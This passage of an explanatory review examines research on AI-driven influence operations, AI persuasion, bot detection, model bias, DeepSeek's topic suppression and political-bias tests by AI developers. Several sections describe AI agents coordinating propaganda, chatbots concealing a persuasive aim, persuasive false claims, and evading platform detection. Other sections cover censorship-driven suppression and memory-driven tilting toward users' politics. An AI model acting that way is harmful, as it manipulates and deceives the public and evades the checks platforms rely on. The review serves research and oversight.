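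USC's press release, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), quotes Luceri as saying that "this is not a future threat: It's already technically possible". The simulation supports the claim that it is technically possible. The release also describes a hypothetical campaign that floods social media before an election with no human in the loop. In the experiment, however, humans chose the goal and the team, and Orlando and colleagues say that their results compare conditions and do not estimate real-world impact.

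Larger simulations have the same difficulty. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) can simulate up to 100,000 agents, and it measures a campaign's effect by comparing a run with a matched run in which the operators are removed. However, the simulated civilians change their beliefs by a rule the researchers set in advance, so the size of the effect depends heavily on that rule. Olejnik and colleagues therefore say that their measure does not estimate real-world persuasion.

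### AI-generated posts on real platforms

Chen, Ye and colleagues, including Ferrara and Luceri, studied 24.7 million posts about the US election made on X from July to September 2024. Their 2025 paper, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, was later retitled *Synthetic Politics*. They asked GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated, and they trained a smaller model to detect AI text using human tweets from 2020 and AI imitations of them. The detectors flagged about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts. About 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images.

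Both detectors had an F1 of 0.96 in testing, but half of the test material was AI-generated. When AI material is rarer, false positives make up a larger share of what is flagged, as they do with rare bots. If the image detector was wrong about 4% of AI images and 4% of other images, which would give that F1, then the 12.3% of images it flagged would imply a true share of about 9%. Roughly three in ten of the flagged images would not be AI-generated. With a 4% error rate on human posts, the text detector would have flagged nearly three times as many posts as it did, so its error rate on them must have been lower, but the 1.4% it flagged could still be largely mistakes. The real error rate for political images is unknown because the non-AI test images came from a general collection of web pictures.

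The 12% figure is still good evidence that AI images were common in election posts by 2024. It doesn't measure deception, because it counts forged photographs and obvious cartoons alike. Chen and colleagues also found that the most influential sharers were more likely to lean right, pay for X's premium service and have high bot scores. The bot scores came from Botometer and are subject to its problems.

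There is less evidence that states are running autonomous campaigns. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write that covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to converse with members of the public, citing among other sources a September 2026 threat report from the AI company Anthropic. Such operations are less autonomous than a network of agents that chooses its own tactics. The fox8 accounts were already using ChatGPT to reply to people in 2023.

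### Can AI change people's minds?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, is the best-known argument that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They gave three reasons. People already have access to more misinformation than they want, so a larger supply would not necessarily increase how much they consume. Better fakes add little, because crude ones already serve the purpose. And there is little evidence that messages tailored to individuals are far more persuasive. Simon and Altay extended the argument to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

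The first reason fits what Eady and colleagues found about Russian posts in 2016, which mostly reached a small group of people who already agreed with them. But all three reasons mainly concern content that people come across, whereas a chatbot can also respond to their arguments. The strongest evidence for the opposing view, from Hackenburg and colleagues, concerns this kind of exchange.

In four experiments, 6,923 people talked by text to either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and the researchers measured participants' agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the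 AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers increased donations to Save the Children by about 7p per person, and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

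Fifty words is about the length of a standard post on X, so an AI limited to posts and short replies loses most of its edge over expert humans. But it still matches them, and an operation can run thousands of copies of a model, far more than the number of champion debaters it could hire.

The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nor was any effect on donations detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few people would give a stranger online. If an operation held such conversations with 1% of a population and the effects carried over unchanged, I estimate that the average opinion would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 some months later. So Simon and his colleagues were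 probably wrong to the extent that they doubted AI's persuasive ability, but right that reach is the limiting factor.

What a persuader hides also matters. In Hackenburg's experiments, the persuader argued openly for a position, but nobody told participants whether it was a human or an AI. An operator can also hide the aim by having a chatbot slip arguments into conversations about other topics.

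A chatbot is probably more persuasive when it hides its aim to persuade. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label did little. But a hidden persuader can say less than an open one, because it has to wait for an opening and keep its case short instead of arguing for a whole conversation. Many influence operations avoid this limit by using fake accounts that argue openly and hide only who runs them.

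### Detecting behaviour instead of text

If text no longer reveals bots, researchers can look at what accounts do instead, as Ferrara recommended in 2023. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026), by researchers in Lausanne and Sydney, is the most direct recent comparison of the two approaches. It used the full Reddit histories of 12,064 users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency.

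They summarised each user as a "policy", meaning the probability that the user takes a particular action in a particular situation. The situation s describes how others have recently engaged with the user, and the action a might be starting a thread or replying to a comment. The simplest version just counts:

π(a | s) = (times the user did a in situation s) / (times the user was in situation s).

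A classifier then learned to separate the Russian accounts from the rest using only these probabilities. The best version reached an F1 of 94.9%, averaged over the two groups, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used the text. When the classifiers were given only a user's first three actions, the scores were 91.4% and 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began with several new threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers tended to reply to other people.

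That is impressive, but one organisation ran these accounts before language models could write convincing posts. The most consistent sign across the 99 accounts was that they seldom replied to anyone, presumably because conversation takes human labour. Language models reduce that labour, and more than a third of fox8's tweets were replies. Eighteen of the Russian accounts already behaved much like ordinary users. Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of errors by replacing 10% of the recorded actions at random. This lowered the simplest version's score by only one point, but random errors are easier to withstand than an operator who knows what the detector looks for.

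Detection that compares accounts with one another may be harder to evade. Ballon reports that the researchers who ran the 50-agent simulation want platforms to check whether accounts share the same content and quickly reinforce one another. Their results give this some support, because the operators' re-share similarity was two to three times that of ordinary agents. But the ordinary agents came from both political camps. Genuine supporters of one candidate would be a fairer comparison, because they would re-share more of the same posts. The 2025 check on state-backed accounts used a similar comparison group, ordinary users from the same regions.

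The simulation also suggests a trade-off between reach and concealment. Collective planning earned the most re-shares from the public but also produced the highest re-share similarity, which would make the operators easier to catch. However, nobody had told these agents to avoid detection. An operator could prompt them to re-share one another less often, and repeating the experiment with that instruction would show how much reach a campaign has to give up to stay hidden.

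## "Should ChatGPT Be Biased?" and the limits of removing bias

Ferrara's work on bots and AI campaigns concerns people who set out to deceive. In *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023), an essay in the online journal *First Monday*, he turned to a problem that often has no culprit. Model bias is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs, for example towards a group, culture, language or political view. Ferrara surveys other people's research and describes five sources of bias in general terms. With examples, several of them from his other writing, they are:

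- Training data: a model absorbs the prejudices and gaps in the material it learns from. One company's recruiting tool learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and favoured male candidates for technical jobs.
- Algorithms: the method of learning can give too much weight to the wrong thing. A widely used health algorithm relied on patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their needs, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients in similar health.
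- Human labelling: annotators bring their own judgements. If they mark harmless posts in African-American English as offensive, a model that learns from their labels will do the same.
- Product design: a company that builds a writing tool mainly for government offices may neglect the needs of everyone else.
- Policy decisions: developers choose what a model may say. OpenAI and Microsoft gave their chatbots guardrails against toxic answers, and similar rules can also exclude legitimate subjects.

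He also lists six types of bias. Demographic bias affects groups such as women or ethnic minorities, and cultural bias repeats stereotypes. Linguistic bias makes models work better in English and a few other dominant languages. Temporal bias comes from the period the training data covers, which leaves a model out of date on current events. Confirmation bias reinforces what people already believe, and ideological or political bias favours particular views.

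Ferrara's list of biases mixes different kinds of problems. It includes a model's lack of information about last month's news, which doesn't wrong people in the way a sexist recruiting tool does.

### Why Ferrara thinks some bias will remain

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models learn patterns from human writing. Some of these patterns are prejudices, and they are often hard to separate from the useful ones.
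2. Somebody has to decide which patterns to remove. Communities disagree about what is acceptable, and "fair" has several reasonable meanings.
3. The people who correct a model have biases too. They include those who compare its answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that steers a model towards the answers people prefer.
4. Language and social norms keep changing, so even a model that satisfied everyone today would need correcting later.

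Ferrara concludes that developers can reduce bias but cannot eliminate it. He doesn't answer the question in his title with a plain yes or no, but he says a biased model can be useful if people understand its limits.

He was more direct in *Eliminating bias in AI may be impossible*, a 2023 article for The Conversation. Ferrara, who grew up in Sicily, wrote it after ChatGPT gave him a joke implying that Sicilians smell. He argued that AI systems should be allowed to be biased, "but in a carefully controlled way". His example is a toxicity detector he developed with colleagues, which lets users choose how much bias to tolerate and accounts for how members of a group talk among themselves. This would suit the moderator of a particular forum, but it is less clear who should choose the setting for a chatbot used by the general public.

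In the essay, Ferrara asks developers to use more representative data, disclose its sources and likely biases, audit their models regularly and work with the communities affected. He also wants people to oversee every stage by curating the training data, guiding fine-tuning, reviewing the outputs and overruling the model when necessary. In sensitive settings, moderators would check answers as the model produces them. These requests are sensible, but he doesn't rank them or say how much bias is acceptable, so a developer could follow all of them and still not know whether a model was ready for release.

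### Three meanings of bias

Whether the argument works depends on what "bias" means. In the broadest sense, a bias is any statistical regularity, such as a tendency to continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris". Nobody can remove bias in this sense, or wants to, because a language model without regularities would produce noise.

Most complaints about bias are about unfair treatment. Developers can often satisfy any one definition of fairness, but they may be unable to satisfy two at once. The essay mentions demographic parity and equalised odds without defining them. Demographic parity means selecting the same share of each group. Equalised odds means selecting the same share of qualified people from each group, and the same share of unqualified people from each group.

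Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. In group A, 60 are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. A perfect recruiting tool would select every qualified person and no one else. This satisfies equalised odds, but it selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B. To achieve parity, the employer could select 45 people from each group. Qualified people in group A would then have a 75% chance of selection, while all 30 qualified people in group B would be selected, along with 15 unqualified people.

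No cleverer tool would avoid the conflict. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the chance that the tool selects a qualified person, and f the chance that it selects an unqualified one. The share of the group selected is

q × t + (1 − q) × f.

If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is (q for A − q for B) × (t − f). This difference is zero only if the groups are equally qualified, or if t equals f, which means being qualified doesn't affect anyone's chance of selection. Choosing between the two criteria requires asking why fewer people in group B are qualified and whether the test of qualification is fair. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, argues in NYU's *AI bias* that the public should take part in such choices.

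Ferrara is right that no model can be fair by every reasonable standard, but this doesn't excuse every failure. For example, ChatGPT could stop producing jokes about Sicilians being smelly without being unfair to anyone else.

The third meaning is political slant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model cannot avoid taking a position on a political topic, and that declining to act isn't neutral either. It also proposes ways to approximate neutrality, which is compatible with Ferrara's view. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, one model can still be much more one-sided than another.

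### Small changes and large effects

Ferrara is also cautious about removing bias because doing so may create new problems. An engineer who deletes the jokes about Sicilians from the training data cannot know in advance how else this will change what the model learns. Ferrara develops this idea in *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), a conceptual paper published in 2024. The term "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where two nearly identical starting points can lead to very different outcomes.

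Ferrara's main examples don't quite show a butterfly effect. The recruiting tool, the health algorithm, and the face recognition systems that made more errors on women and people with darker skin all produced serious unfairness, but the causes were not small. The recruiting tool learned from a heavily male pool of applicants, and the health algorithm's use of cost to measure medical need was a central design decision. To demonstrate a butterfly effect, researchers would have to train two models on almost the same data and find that they treated a group very differently.

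Feedback loops, which Ferrara also discusses, illustrate this better. Two districts might have equal crime, but 11 recorded offences in one and 10 in the other. If police always patrol the district with more records, and record one offence per patrol, the records will show 111 offences against 10 after 100 patrols.

Ferrara adds that a large bias may sometimes have little effect. If so, developers can't judge the harm from the size of the bias and need to measure its effects on people. Corrections may also have side effects, so developers should retest a model after each one, but that risk is a weak reason to leave a known fault uncorrected.

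### The DeepSeek audit

Bias can also be deliberate. China's rules require generative AI to conform to state ideology. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for the effects in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

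The model gave neither reasoning nor an answer on 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9%). Four of these requests produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank. To find subtler suppression, the researchers calculated a relevance score for each of the other topics:

relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

The score was zero on 72 topics, about 11%, meaning the model used words from the topic in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. Law, politics and history had the highest rates of suppression. There was no suppression in technology, the environment or any of the 20 comparison topics.

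The error message is the best evidence of a deliberate rule, because a model is unlikely to learn it by imitating ordinary text. The 11% is less certain, because an answer that paraphrased the topic would score zero just like one that evaded it. The comparison also used only 20 harmless topics. Even if 11% of harmless topics scored zero, there would be about a 9% chance of finding none among 20. The overall distribution of scores is firmer evidence, with significantly lower scores on sensitive topics, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for broader themes (p = 0.029).

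Qiu and colleagues then tried to identify what was missing. They gave R1's reasoning to a second DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have produced. Words that appeared only in V3's replies included "government", "transparency", "objective", "comment", "suggestion" and "improve". The researchers took this as a sign that R1 avoids evaluation and accountability. But V3 would also use several of these words if it treated the reasoning as a draft to review. Repeating the word count on the comparison topics would help separate the two explanations.

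Their evidence of propaganda is weaker still. On broad themes, R1 used "innovation", "enhance", "influence" and "face" more often than V3 did. These words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, but also in plenty of other places, and on specific events R1 used "influence" less often than V3.

The audit therefore shows that DeepSeek's service blocked a few topics and probably avoided others. It can't show how much of that avoidance came from policy, because a model trained on a censored internet might leave out the same things without being instructed to. Qiu and colleagues list training data among the possible causes.

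### How developers measure political bias

American developers face political pressure of their own. An executive order in July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, although it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). That October, OpenAI published its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It used about 500 questions: 100 topics, each worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

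- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the most bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of the total would be 1% of the political ones.

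For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and had its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. OpenAI had just called GPT-5 its least biased model, and it came fifth, though Anthropic ran it without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and ran the Claude models with theirs.

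A developer that uses its own model as the judge invites suspicion, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But the models could agree and still be wrong. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that hadn't done what the user asked. Rewarding equal treatment could also penalise a model for being accurate when the evidence favours one side.

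Outside tests give more mixed results. Researchers led from Chalmers University of Technology had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, according to the university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, even though Anthropic gave Grok 4 a high score. Both findings may be right, because a model can help both sides equally when asked and still lean one way by default. The versions of Grok may also have differed. The Israeli news site Walla (2026) reported on a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT presented left-wing positions in 80% of its answers. The gap between that figure and OpenAI's 0.01% shows how much the results depend on the questions and on what counts as bias.

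These tests answer some of Ferrara's concerns. Developers now audit their models and publish the methods, and Anthropic released its test for others to use. OpenAI also reports in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, which resembles his request to involve communities. Political slant is only one of his six types of bias, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a separate test for social bias. Both companies tested mainly American politics, so they would probably have missed the kind of suppression that the DeepSeek audit looked for. Ferrara also emphasises human oversight, but models do most of the grading in the political tests.

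Ferrara recommends reducing bias by letting users customise a model, but adapting a model to its users may also increase bias. ChatGPT can adapt to people through its memory of earlier conversations, and Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested the effect of this memory just before the 2026 midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 American users who asked the same election questions with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift that came mostly from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Anthropic's test would not detect this shift, because it evaluates one reply to one short request at a time.
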